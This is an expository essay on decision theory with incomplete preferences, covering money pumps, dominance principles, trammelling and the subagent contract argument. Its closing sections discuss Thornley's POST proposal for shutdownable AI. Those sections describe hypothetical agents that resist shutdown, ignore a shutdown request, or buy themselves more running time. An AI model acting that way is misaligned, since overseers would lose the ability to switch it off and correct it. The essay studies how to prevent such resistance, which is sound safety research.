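Hare's puzzle can be extended with a third box that contains A on heads and B on tails. This box offers the same chances of the same prizes as the plain box, but the sweetened box is better than it in both states, with A+ instead of A on heads and B+ instead of B on tails. If the agent is indifferent between the third box and the plain one, Transitivity requires it to prefer the sweetened box to the plain one, which contradicts the state-by-state view. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody presents this conflict as an impossibility result and observes that defenders of the state-by-state view have a principled reply. They can deny that the agent is indifferent between the plain box and the third box, because it has a gap between their contents in both states.

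Francis and Gustafsson argue that this solution has a serious drawback. Suppose C is worse than both A and B in every way the agent cares about. For example, A could be an apple, B an orange, and C eating poison. The argument uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | C | B | A |
| Gamble 3 | B | C | A |
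| Gamble 4 | B | A | C |

1. Gambles 1 and 2 both give B in state 2. By the *Sure-Thing Principle*, the agent can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. What remains is an even chance of A or C in both gambles, with the states swapped. A and C are fully comparable, so the agent should be indifferent.
2. Gambles 2 and 3 differ only in swapping B and C, and gambles 3 and 4 only in swapping A and C. The agent should be indifferent in both cases for the same reason.
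3. By Transitivity, it is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4.
4. Both of these give C in state 3. Ignoring that state, the agent is indifferent between A in state 1 with B in state 2, and B in state 1 with A in state 2.

Step 4 compares the third box with the plain box. So the agent should be indifferent between them, and must prefer the sweetened box.

The argument never assumes that the agent can rank A against B. A defender of the state-by-state view could deny that the agent should be indifferent in steps 1 and 2, but those steps don't involve incomparable outcomes, and Francis and Gustafsson think that denying indifference there would mean giving up almost all reasoning based on chances. The Sure-Thing Principle is also hard for this defender to reject, because we would expect someone who compares gambles state by state to ignore states in which the gambles don't differ. The defender's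 remaining option is to reject Transitivity.

In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) similarly argues that any plausible theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate Transitivity if it includes the principle that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse (the Never Worse Principle). Agents who follow such a theory are open to another money pump, and Doody considers the money-pump argument for Transitivity more serious than the one for Completeness.

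The problem can be worse under a stricter form of the state-by-state view, which requires the agent to prefer one gamble to another if it is never worse and is better in at least one state. Francis and Gustafsson apply this requirement to three gambles, here called P, Q and R, over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A+ | B | A |
| Q | A | A+ | B |
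| R | B | A | A+ |

P gives a better outcome than Q in state 1, and the agent has a gap between their outcomes in the other two states, so it must prefer P to Q. Likewise, it must prefer Q to R because of state 2, and R to P because of state 3. Its preferences form a cycle, although all three gambles offer equal chances of A+, A and B.

Now suppose the agent holds P and can swap it for R by giving up half a point on each scale. It still strictly prefers R, because even after that loss it gets half a point more on each scale in state 3, and the gaps in the other states remain. It then gives up the same amount to swap R for Q, and again to swap Q for P. It ends up back with P, but with a point and a half less on each scale in every state. Unlike in the single-souring tree, the agent strictly prefers to make every swap.

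### Does judging by chances do better?

*Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* (Peterson 2015) shows that prospectism is also vulnerable to a money pump. An agent swaps A+ for B and then B for A, as in the single-souring tree. Each swap is permissible because some way of filling in the gaps in the agent's preferences favours it. The agent then pays a small amount to get A+ back, ending with what it started with, minus the payment. Peterson argues that we should reject any theory that permits agents to make a series of choices they know in advance will lead to a sure loss.

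This pump involves no chance, so it doesn't help us choose between the two views. The state-by-state view permits the same three swaps. The pump is also non-forcing, and both DSM and the status-quo rule prevent the loss. The philosopher Nicolas Espinoza suggested a form of the status-quo rule as a reply.

Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* raises a different objection, which does bear on the choice. Prospectism sometimes requires an agent to take an option that can't turn out better than the alternative and might turn out worse. For example, if every outcome of gamble Q above is improved by half a point on each scale, Q averages half a point more than P on each scale, so prospectism requires the agent to take it. But in state 1 the agent would have done better with P, and in the other two states it has no preference between the outcomes. Doody thinks the agent has a compelling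 reason to take P and that calling this choice irrational is implausible. According to Francis and Gustafsson, he holds only that choosing P is permissible, which avoids the requirement that produced the cycle.

### Which gambles are dominated?

Judging by chances can mean two things. Prospectism compares the expected values of gambles on every way of filling in the gaps in the agent's preferences. Stochastic Dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson defend, is less demanding. It requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. Ralf Bader had argued in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that agents should compare gambles this way even when some outcomes are not comparable.

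The table shows whether the agent must reject the gamble on the left in favour of the one beside it. "State by state" here means the stricter form, under which it is enough for a gamble to be better in at least one state and worse in none.

| Gamble | Alternative | Prospectism | Stochastic Dominance | State by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither of Elga's bets | both bets | yes | yes | yes |
| Plain box | sweetened box | yes | yes | no |
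| Mystery job | plain job | yes | no | no |
| P | improved Q | yes | yes | no |
| Improved Q | P | no | no | yes |

The dispute doesn't affect Elga's bets, because taking both pays more than refusing both in either state. The two ways of judging by chances differ on the job offer. Stochastic Dominance doesn't settle the choice, because none of the packages is at least as good as another, while averaging favours the plain job. The last two rows show that the views can give opposite verdicts on the same pair.

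Although the plain box is dominated, an agent that takes it never ends up with a prize it likes less than the one in the other box. This changes if the agent faces more than one such pair of boxes, with separate coin tosses, and cares about its total scores. Suppose it takes the plain box in each of two pairs. If the coins land differently, it gets A and B, a total of (14, 14). The sweetened boxes would have given it A+ and B+, a total of (16, 16). If the coins land the same way, it has a gap between the two totals. So it has an even chance of a total it likes less than the one from the sweetened boxes, and no chance of a total it likes more. With a hundred pairs, the chance of a worse total is about 91%.

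This is another dominated sequence, except that the loss now depends on chance. Each choice of a plain box is permissible on the state-by-state view, but together these choices are likely to leave the agent worse off on both scales. A defender of the view could apply it to the whole plan instead, because always taking the plain box can turn out worse. That would remove the reason for calling the plan permissible, but it wouldn't forbid the plan. To do that, the defender needs a further principle, and the obvious candidate is the strict one that makes P, Q and R form a cycle.

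An agent that chooses among whole plans has to settle this before it starts so that it knows which plans to discard. Petersen's results for trees with chance assume that the agent averages over what might happen, so it discards the plan of always taking the plain box. Under the strict state-by-state rule, an agent offered P, Q and R would have to discard all three, leaving no plans for DSM to select from.

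## Do the protective rules make preferences complete after all?

An agent that picks one plan and keeps to it can behave exactly like an agent with complete preferences. If rules such as DSM always have this effect, they prevent dominated outcomes only by removing the gaps from the agent's behaviour. Petersen calls this process *trammelling* and argues that DSM mostly avoids it. Wentworth and Lorell go further, claiming that an agent with gaps has a reason to complete its preferences deliberately, because it would then do better even by its original preferences.

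### A contract about pizza

In 2019 Wentworth argued that a market, or a committee whose members each have a veto, has incomplete preferences and that nobody can exploit it. He changed his mind when another researcher pointed out that the members could make contracts with each other. *Why Not Subagents?* develops this objection with an example in which two people, John and David, share a pizza. A higher number means that a person likes a topping more.

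| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David get a few offers to swap their pizza for one with a random topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

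Before the offers start, they could each agree to give up that veto. As a pair, they would then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. But David might be worse off if the deal left them with anchovy less often. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have each person give up his veto at random, with probabilities that keep the overall chance of anchovy the same.

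Suppose John and David start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The table shows their chances of ending up with each topping, out of 125.

| Contract | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13 | 29 | 21 | 61 |
| Only John gives up his veto | 1 | 7 | 28 | 28 | 61 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 1 | 7 | 37 | 19 | 61 |
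| John gives up his veto, David does so with probability 7/9 | 1 | 7 | 35 | 21 | 61 |

Compared with having no contract, the last contract lowers the probability of mushroom by 6/125, raises the probability of pepperoni by the same amount, and changes nothing else, so both people gain however strongly David likes anchovy.

### Which gaps give a reason to commit?

The argument applies to *strongly incomplete* preferences, in which the agent prefers Y to X but has no preference between Z and either of them. In the pizza example, X is mushroom, Y is pepperoni and Z is anchovy. The two-scale agent's preferences are also strongly incomplete, because it prefers A to A− and has a preferential gap between B and each of them.

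Wentworth and Lorell claim that an agent with such preferences can always gain from a commitment like the one above. Committing to swap X for Z with some probability makes the agent end up with Z more often, while committing to swap Z for Y with some probability makes it end up with Z less often. Some pair of probabilities makes the two effects on Z cancel out, so the only change is that the agent gets Y more often and X less often.

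They also claim that a utility function fits any preferences that are not strongly incomplete. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z. Then it has none between X and Z either, since otherwise its preferences would be strongly incomplete.
2. The options therefore fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group.
3. If the agent prefers one member of a group to one member of another, it prefers every member of the first group to every member of the other.
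4. The groups can therefore be ranked, and each can get a number.

An agent with strongly incomplete preferences thus has a reason to keep making commitments until a utility function fits its choices. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". They draw a similar lesson for economics. If no single utility function describes a market, someone could in principle earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts. (One commenter replied that contracts can be expensive and that traders with private information can't always reach every deal that would benefit them both.)

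### What the argument assumes

If John and David disagree about how likely each offer is, they may not find probabilities that suit them both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the two could then bet against each other or buy insurance, but do not work this out.

Each relevant trade must also have some chance of coming up. A commenter described two people who each prefer to live and would not trade their life for the other's. If one of them accepts death in return for a later trade, that trade can't happen because nobody can reverse the death. Another commenter treated this as a case where the later trade has zero probability. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument doesn't fully cover such cases. Completing the preferences would then add only a preference that the agent never acts on, so the agent would gain nothing from it.

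The balancing method also doesn't always find the best contract. Suppose offers to swap Z for Y are three times as common as offers to swap X for Z. One commenter calculated that the agent should then always swap X for Z but swap Z for Y only a third of the time. If it gets one offer of each kind, it misses the improvement from X to Y two-thirds of the time. Wentworth replied that the argument only requires *some* contract to be an improvement, because an agent that still has strongly incomplete preferences can look for another.

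A more serious difficulty, which the essay discusses, is that John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell say this makes sense if something else sets the preferences in advance, such as a designer, evolution or the process that trains an AI system. They also suggest replacing each person's liking for a topping with the topping's value as a step towards later trades. That value can change as time runs out or people learn more, so the contract would probably have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

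### An agent that thinks ahead

Thornley objects in the comments that the essay considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, the status-quo rule, under which the agent rejects any trade that either subagent dislikes. In the single-sweetening tree, an agent that follows the Caprice Rule avoids stopping at A without needing a contract.

An agent that doesn't think ahead would miss A+, but Thornley argues that this gives it no reason to complete its preferences, because it doesn't know what it missed. An agent that knows about the sequence of trades can use the Caprice Rule instead. A designer with more foresight might still complete the agent's preferences for it, but then the argument is about what designers or training processes do, and a designer could equally decide to leave them incomplete.

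This is a good reply to the claim that capable agents will complete their own preferences. It is less reassuring about training, which could favour agents that get A+ more often even if the agents never realise they had been missing it. Thornley accepts that training might make incompleteness hard to preserve.

Thornley also questions whether completing the preferences would always help a short-sighted agent. Suppose it will face one of two trees, each with probability 1/2:

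- It keeps A, or takes B and then chooses between B and A+.
- It keeps B, or takes A and then chooses between A and B+.

The agent can't tell the trees apart at the first choice, and it picks A with probability p. It gets a dominated outcome if it stops at A in the first tree or at B in the second. If the trees are equally likely, the probability of a dominated outcome is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, so a designer cannot reduce it by making the agent favour A or B. If the first tree has probability 0.6, always picking B reduces the probability to 0.4. But the agent then never ends up with A or B+, so always picking B doesn't simply replace worse outcomes with better ones.

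The example overlooks commitments about the second choice. If the agent would otherwise toss a coin at both steps, the designer could make it always choose A+ over B and B+ over A. The chance of ending up with A then falls from 3/8 to 1/4, and the chance of A+ rises from 1/8 to 1/4. The chances of B and B+ change in the same way. This is the kind of improvement Wentworth and Lorell describe, and the resulting choices fit a utility function that assigns one value to both A and B and a higher value to both A+ and B+. Thornley's stronger point is therefore that an agent with foresight doesn't need this help from its designer.

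### When the agent doesn't know what it will be offered

Wentworth answers that foresight isn't enough, because an agent can think ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. John and David may have to decide about anchovy before they know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. This uncertainty is one reason he is doubtful about relying on small decision trees.

Thornley replies that the agent can treat the unknown offer as a gamble. Suppose the agent can keep A or take B, and if it takes B, there is a 50% chance that it will later be offered a swap of B for A+. It then has three plans.

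| Plan | Result | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A | (10, 4) |
| Take B and refuse A+ | B | (4, 10) |
| Take B and accept A+ if offered | even chance of A+ or B | (7.5, 7.5) |

None of these averages is at least as high as another on both scales, so the Caprice Rule permits all three plans. If the agent keeps A, it isn't choosing a dominated plan. Thornley says the same method works in larger trees, and that the agent won't change its preferences because of a loss caused by a wrong picture of the tree either.

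However, Wentworth and Lorell's point about randomisation applies again if the agent tosses a coin to choose among permitted plans. A toss between the first two plans gives an even chance of A or B. The third plan gives an even chance of A+ or B, which is better however we complete the agent's preferences. The agent can therefore pick any single plan in the table, but it shouldn't toss a coin between the first two.

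The agent could safely toss a coin between the first and third plans, which are equally good if income has a weight of 7/12, or between the second and third, which are equally good at 5/12. In general, a random mix of plans is undominated by other mixes only if there is one weight at which every plan in the mix is best. So an agent that cares about two scales and chooses only undominated mixes will look, within any one decision, as if it were using a fixed weight. This limits which plans it can randomise between, but it doesn't make the agent's preferences complete, since the agent could use a different weight in its next decision.

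### The mule between hay and water

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen begins his discussion of trammelling, part of which he wrote with Eric Chen, by distinguishing what an agent may choose from what it does choose. In his example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but it could equally have set off towards the other.

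The single-souring tree works in the same way. An agent with DSM that gives up A will keep B and refuse A−, so afterwards it acts as if it preferred B to A−. Petersen says this is harmless because A− was never acceptable. A and B were both permissible at the start, and the agent ended up with one of them without losing its preferential gap between them.

If the agent foresees later choices, or at least assigns them probabilities, its decision tree already includes them and its plan covers them. Petersen therefore argues that following the plan doesn't reduce the range of outcomes the agent could permissibly have aimed for. This is a conceptual argument rather than a theorem, and he invites sceptical readers to rely instead on his results for agents that discover new choices.

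### Choices the agent did not foresee

An agent may think it has reached the end of a tree and then discover another choice. Petersen's *Global-DSM* extends DSM to these cases. A plan is permissible in the newly discovered part of the tree if and only if:

- DSM permits it when we look at the new part on its own; and
- there is no other such plan that DSM permits in the original and new parts taken together, while excluding this one.

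Under Global-DSM, the agent takes into account what it already knew it could have had. It ignores discoveries it might have made on branches it didn't take, since it can no longer reach those branches and may never learn what it would have found there.

Suppose first that the new choice brings no new outcomes. The agent initially knows it can get A, B or A−, and it picks B. It then discovers that it can keep B or go on to a choice between A and A−. Global-DSM permits it to end up with A or B, just as DSM did before the discovery, and still excludes A−. Petersen proves that, in trees without chance, the agent can still choose between the initially acceptable outcomes whenever the set of available outcomes doesn't change.

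Discovering a new outcome can make a difference. For example, the agent might know only about A and B, pick B, and then learn that it can swap B for something else.

| New option | Permitted in the new part | Permitted in the whole tree | Permitted by Global-DSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A− | B or A− | A or B | B |
| A+ | B or A+ | B or A+ | B or A+ |
| B+ | B+ | A or B+ | B+ |

In the first row, the agent must keep B although it has a preferential gap between B and A−. Petersen counts this as trammelling because the agent chose between A and B, then faced a new choice between B and A−, and never compared all three in a single decision. In the last row, the agent takes the option it prefers.

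Surprises can still leave the agent with a worse outcome than it could have had. For instance, it might pick A and later learn that B would have led to A+. An agent with complete preferences can be unlucky in the same way, so Petersen doesn't count this against incomplete preferences.

Complete preferences would help with one kind of surprise, which explains why Petersen assumes Transitivity here. The teacher discussed earlier ranks Dana above Eva and Eva above Finn, but leaves Dana and Finn unranked. Suppose the teacher gives a prize to Finn instead of Dana, and then learns that it could go to Eva. Keeping Finn means passing over Eva, and switching to Eva means choosing someone ranked below Dana. A teacher with transitive preferences would have ranked Dana above Finn, and so would not have chosen Finn over Dana. An earlier version of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* states that transitive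 preferences are enough to prevent such foreseeable mistakes when no chance is involved.

### How many gaps survive?

Petersen limits the effect of new outcomes by sorting all possible options into *comparability classes*. The agent can compare any two options in the same class and no two options from different classes. The A-versions and B-versions in the two-scale example form two such classes. Petersen proves that the number of options between which the agent's choice is guaranteed to stay open is at least the number of classes. The idea is simple:

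1. Take a best option from each class.
2. The agent prefers nothing in the same class to it, because it is the best there.
3. The agent prefers nothing in another class to it, because it can't compare them.
4. Neither condition of Global-DSM can therefore exclude it, however many other options the agent has seen.

If A+ is the best of the A-versions and B is the best of the B-versions, the agent may choose either A+ or B whenever both are available. Petersen concludes that, no matter how many choices the agent faces, it never gets trammelled between some options. The abstract of a talk, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, presents this result as a limit on how far complete preferences could account for the agent's behaviour.

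The guarantee covers only the best option in each class, and an agent may rarely get to choose between those. For example, if the agent has turned down A+ for B−, and B− is now the best B-version it can get, it must refuse any A-version worse than A+ that it discovers later, even though it has a gap between that version and B−. With two classes of a hundred options each, the result guarantees an open choice between only two options, although more may remain open in practice.

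The options must also fall into separate classes, which they often don't. In the two-scale example, (16, 10) is better than both A and B. The agent can compare (16, 10) with each of them but can't compare A with B, so no sorting into classes works. Sausage causes the same problem in the pizza example. Petersen's result fits agents that never compare options across some fixed boundary better than it fits agents whose gaps come from weighing two scales. He also leaves out trees in which the agent faces both chance and unforeseen choices.

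Petersen acknowledges that his results don't protect every gap. He argues that complete trammelling won't happen, so the relevant question is whether the gaps that matter for a particular purpose will disappear.

### Does DSM complete the preferences at the start?

Wentworth objects that Petersen's definition of trammelling misses the problem. As he understands DSM, the agent picks a plan at the first moment and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that match the plan. Not knowing beforehand which complete preferences it will end up with doesn't solve the problem. On this view, all the trammelling happens at the start, and the agent's behaviour afterwards is what matters.

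Petersen replies that even the first choice doesn't reveal complete preferences. Suppose the agent can choose from A, A+ and B, and picks B. We can't conclude that it prefers B to A+, because it may pick A+ when it gets the same choice again. We also can't conclude that it is indifferent between them. If it were, it would pick B+ from A+, B and B+, since B+ is better than B and therefore better than anything equally good, but an agent with a gap may still pick A+.

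This answers the claim that the agent *has* complete preferences once it has chosen. Wentworth could still say that an agent with one plan for its whole future never faces a separate choice that would show its preferences to be incomplete. That is true if the agent is resolute, but DSM alone doesn't bind it to its first plan. In a tree without chance, an agent that sets out for A may turn towards B, provided that both were acceptable at the start and it can still reach B. The agent looks as if it has complete preferences only if it also habitually sticks to its plans.

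Another participant in the discussion objected that in the single-sweetening tree, an agent with DSM reliably picks B over A, although it has a gap between them. Petersen answered that the agent may still end up with either A+ or B. The agent has to take the first step because it prefers A+ to A, not because it has any preference between A and B. But this requirement shows that an agent may have to move from one kind of good to the other to avoid a dominated outcome.

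In later replies, Wentworth restates his concern in terms of *revealed preferences*, the preferences we can infer from an agent's behavior. He wants an agent that spends resources to get more of each kind of good but never to switch between kinds. DSM alone doesn't guarantee this. It permits an agent with A = (10, 4) to give up one point on each scale to switch to B, because the agent has a gap between A and the resulting B− = (3, 9). Petersen agrees that, for Thornley's purposes, permissibility isn't enough and the agent needs further rules about how to choose.

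### Would complete preferences be easier to build?

Critics also question whether gaps are worth having, even if DSM preserves them. They say that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, someone could build a similarly capable agent with complete preferences, and it would often be simpler. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that an agent with gaps lacks only a rule for breaking ties, and that the choice of rule wouldn't matter much.

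The two-scale agent's preferences are easy to complete. The designer could give income a weight of 0.5 and have the agent maximise the weighted score, which would also make planning easier.

But the choice of tie-breaking rule can matter a lot when the gaps are wide. A weight of 0.9 makes A = (10, 4) worth 9.4 and B = (4, 10) worth 4.6, and a weight of 0.1 reverses these values. Agents with these two weights would pursue very different things, even though both weights are compatible with all of the original agent's strict preferences. An agent that is simpler to build also won't meet the designer's needs if the designer wants behaviour that only gaps can produce, and one critic accepts that DSM could be useful for this. The objection is stronger as a prediction about what designers will build when they have no particular reason to want gaps.

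### Fitting, predicting and paying

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "acts as if its preferences were complete" to mean different things.

The claim that the rules make preferences complete may mean that a utility function fits the agent's behaviour afterwards. For one finished sequence without chance, such a function is easy to find, so we learn little from it. If the agent ended up with B, we can use a function that ranks B highest. Thornley gives the example of an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+. This looks inconsistent with complete preferences if each trade is a separate decision, but a function that ranks A highest fits the sequence if the agent simply took a roundabout route to A.

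It may instead mean that we could have *predicted* the behaviour. In that case gaps matter, because the function that fits the agent's choice of B today may wrongly predict that it will choose B tomorrow. One critic replies that a designer who would be happy with any of several complete rankings could pick one at random and build it into the agent. That would reproduce the unpredictability of the first choice, but not of later, separate ones. An agent with gaps could choose differently then, and the designer's agent could not.

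Finally, it may mean that the agent would give something up to complete its preferences. An agent with the status-quo rule would do so if it could foresee the single-sweetening tree and change its rule. Making a commitment lets it get A+ = (11, 5) instead of A = (10, 4), so it would still gain after giving up less than one point on each scale.

An agent with DSM would not pay to make a commitment. If it can reach the same outcome without committing, paying a fee only gives it a worse version of that outcome, and DSM rules out that plan. When Wentworth suggested that an agent with gaps would commit itself in the same way as a group of subagents, Petersen asked for an example of a commitment that the agent would strictly prefer to following DSM. Wentworth had said that he had not worked through the mathematics, and he did not give an example in the exchange.

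The fee must also bring the agent no other benefit. For example, an agent that knows it will toss a coin at every gap, whatever it plans now, could gain by paying to restrict its later choices.

DSM gives an agent no reason to refuse to complete its preferences if it loses nothing by doing so and the completed preferences lead to an outcome that was already acceptable. Wentworth notes that in Thornley's examples, the agent never prefers to keep its preferences incomplete. Thornley accepts that this indifference remains a problem. One commenter describes the Caprice Rule as a lazy way of completing preferences, because each rejected option restricts later choices. Thornley replies that the preferences would become complete only after the agent had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. An agent could also complete its preferences in a single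 step by adopting a tie-breaking rule for all future choices. DSM would permit this but gives the agent no reason to do it.

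## What follows for AI systems designed to have incomplete preferences?

Elliott Thornley relies on preferential gaps to keep his proposed AI systems willing to shut down, so it matters a great deal whether the gaps last in these systems, even though it matters little for many other agents.

### The shutdown problem

The *shutdown problem* is how to design a capable agent that people can still switch off. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley requires such an agent to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not to try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently.

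The second requirement is difficult because an agent can usually achieve more of what it wants by staying on. Thornley has proved that, under his assumptions, an agent that can affect how likely the button is to be pressed will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. So it leaves the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

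Indifference would be a fragile way to keep an agent from preferring one shutdown time to another. If an agent is indifferent between shutting down early with three coins and shutting down late with three coins, it prefers shutting down late with four coins to shutting down early with three. The designer would have to restore indifference whenever the agent's prospects changed. Thornley's proposal relies on a preferential gap, which can survive such changes.

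### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A *trajectory* is everything that happens from when an agent starts until it shuts down, and its length is how long that takes. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

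On Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This is stricter than Maximality, which lets an agent with no preference between two options always take the one on the left. The definition suits AI systems because we can test them by offering the same choice many times, but it counts a habit of picking the same option as a preference.

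### An example with two shutdown times

Suppose an agent collects coins and can shut down early or late. It first sets a timer to one of the two times. It can then leave the timer alone and collect 3 coins, or reset the timer to the other time, which takes so long that the agent collects only 1.

| First choice | Second choice | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| early | leave the timer | early, 3 coins |
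| early | reset it | late, 1 coin |
| late | leave the timer | late, 3 coins |
| late | reset it | early, 1 coin |

The agent prefers 3 coins to 1 when the shutdown time is the same, and POST rules out any other preference here, so the agent may pick either option at each choice. As in the four-outcome tree, if it picks at random with equal odds both times, it has an even chance of ending up with 1 coin when it could have had 3 with the same shutdown time. The gaps in its preferences are also as wide as possible, so if it could keep resetting the timer, it might do so until it had no time left to collect anything.

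The memory rule and DSM both prevent this loss. Under either rule, an agent that chooses the early time has turned down "late, 3 coins", so it cannot end up with "late, 1 coin". If it chooses the late time, it cannot go back to the early one. The best trajectory of each length is still permissible at the start, which agrees with the result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* about options in separate comparability classes.

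Suppose the agent has chosen to shut down late, and a person then asks it to shut down early. It collects 1 coin if it complies and 3 if it ignores the request. Under POST, it has no preference between these outcomes, so an agent that chooses at random with equal odds complies half the time. An agent with the memory rule never complies, because "early, 1 coin" is worse than the "early, 3 coins" it turned down. Complying would also violate DSM for the same reason.

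The result is the same if ignoring the request costs a coin and the agent expected the request from the start. It must then finish late with 2 coins, even though it has no preference between that and complying. By following the rules, the agent avoids a dominated trajectory, but only by keeping the shutdown time it first picked. Such trammelling is harmless when a mule chooses between hay and water, but here it defeats the purpose of the design.

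### From trajectories to lotteries

Thornley agrees that people want an agent that never resists shutdown, not one that resists at random. He answers that agents in the real world are uncertain about when they will shut down, so they choose between *lotteries* over trajectories.

Thornley calls two lotteries *same-length* if they give a positive probability to exactly the same shutdown times, even if the probabilities differ. For example, if early and late shutdown are the only possibilities, an option with a 99% chance of early shutdown and an option with a 1% chance are same-length. He expects competent agents always to be choosing between same-length lotteries. If an agent gave some shutdown time zero probability, no evidence could change its mind, and it might accept any bet against that time, however bad the terms.

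Thornley's argument then goes as follows:

1. POST, together with three further conditions, implies that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.
2. If an agent lacks a preference between several lotteries, it prefers not to pay to make some of them more likely. He calls this condition ILPACS, short for *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*.
3. The agent therefore never pays to make one shutdown time more likely than another. This is *Neutrality*.
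4. Resisting shutdown almost always uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goals.
5. An agent that follows Neutrality and Maximality therefore does not resist whenever resisting is costly in this way.

He illustrates step 3 with an agent that cares only about making paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
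|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown is early or late, so it allows shutdown.

This reasoning can look like a well-known mistake. Suppose a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. You would rather not have paid whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, yet you should probably pay because paying makes the damage less likely. Thornley replies that the argument against paying fails because you prefer paying and having an intact windshield to not paying and having a smashed one. The POST-agent has no such preference between a late trajectory and an early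 one.

Neutrality sometimes doesn't determine which option the agent chooses. Suppose one option adds $1 to a user's account immediately, and another adds $3 later if the agent is still running. The first is better if shutdown is early, and the second is better if it is late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, under which the agent adds up each option's expected utilities across shutdown times, ignoring how likely each time is. The first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

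Neutrality+ assigns a single score to each lottery over the same shutdown times. The agent's preferences are therefore complete over all the choices it is expected to face in deployment, as Thornley acknowledges in a footnote. The gaps in its preferences matter in training, where the agent chooses between trajectories of known length. If everything goes as planned, the deployed agent will not face the timer example, whose outcomes are certain, so it will not need the memory rule or DSM to handle it.

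### When resisting costs nothing

Thornley discusses cases in which step 4 fails. An agent might resist shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the best site. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all.

The case is harder when the agent learns something from surviving. Suppose it resists, avoids early shutdown and takes this as evidence that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Neutrality no longer requires it to allow shutdown, because resisting now looks better if shutdown is late. If we measure utility in paperclips, Neutrality+ requires it to resist, because resisting scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3.

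Thornley's best reply is that surviving after spending very few resources on resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a feeble attempt to a serious one. In his example, the feeble attempt raises the agent's chance of avoiding early shutdown from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects agents to learn more from being allowed to continue than from overcoming resistance. These replies make serious resistance less likely in such cases, but they are weaker than the argument from Neutrality alone because they depend on what the agent believes about itself and about people.

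### Is it a mistake to pay for better odds?

The step from POST to Neutrality depends heavily on ILPACS. Thornley defends ILPACS with the example of an ice cream shop where a wheel determines your flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. He says this holds whether your preferences are complete or incomplete.

ILPACS is clearly right if an agent is indifferent between the options, but less clearly right if it has a preferential gap between them. Take the two-scale agent and a fair coin that gives it A = (10, 4) or B = (4, 10), where the first number is income and the second is enjoyment. The agent averages 7 points on each scale. Suppose it can give up a point on each scale, whichever option it gets, to raise the chance of B to 99%. It then averages 3.06 on income and 8.94 on enjoyment. Neither lottery has the higher average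 on both scales, so prospectism permits the trade. Stochastic Dominance does not forbid it either, but ILPACS does.

Someone who can't decide between being a lawyer and a musician might reasonably pay a little to improve their chances of one career, so a competent agent with preferential gaps need not satisfy ILPACS. ILPACS fits agents that judge each class of outcomes separately. According to Thornley, Petersen has derived Neutrality from a principle of this kind in unpublished work. Designers would have to instil this way of judging as well as the gaps.

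Thornley also argues that training will instil ILPACS. Suppose a coffee-fetching agent bribed the barista to make it more likely to get the right-hand cup than an identical left-hand one. The bribe would waste the user's money, so training would discourage it. But while the user in this example doesn't care which cup arrives, users often care whether an agent runs long enough to finish the job, so the same training might reward an agent for buying more time.

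### Neutral choices that add up to a worse plan

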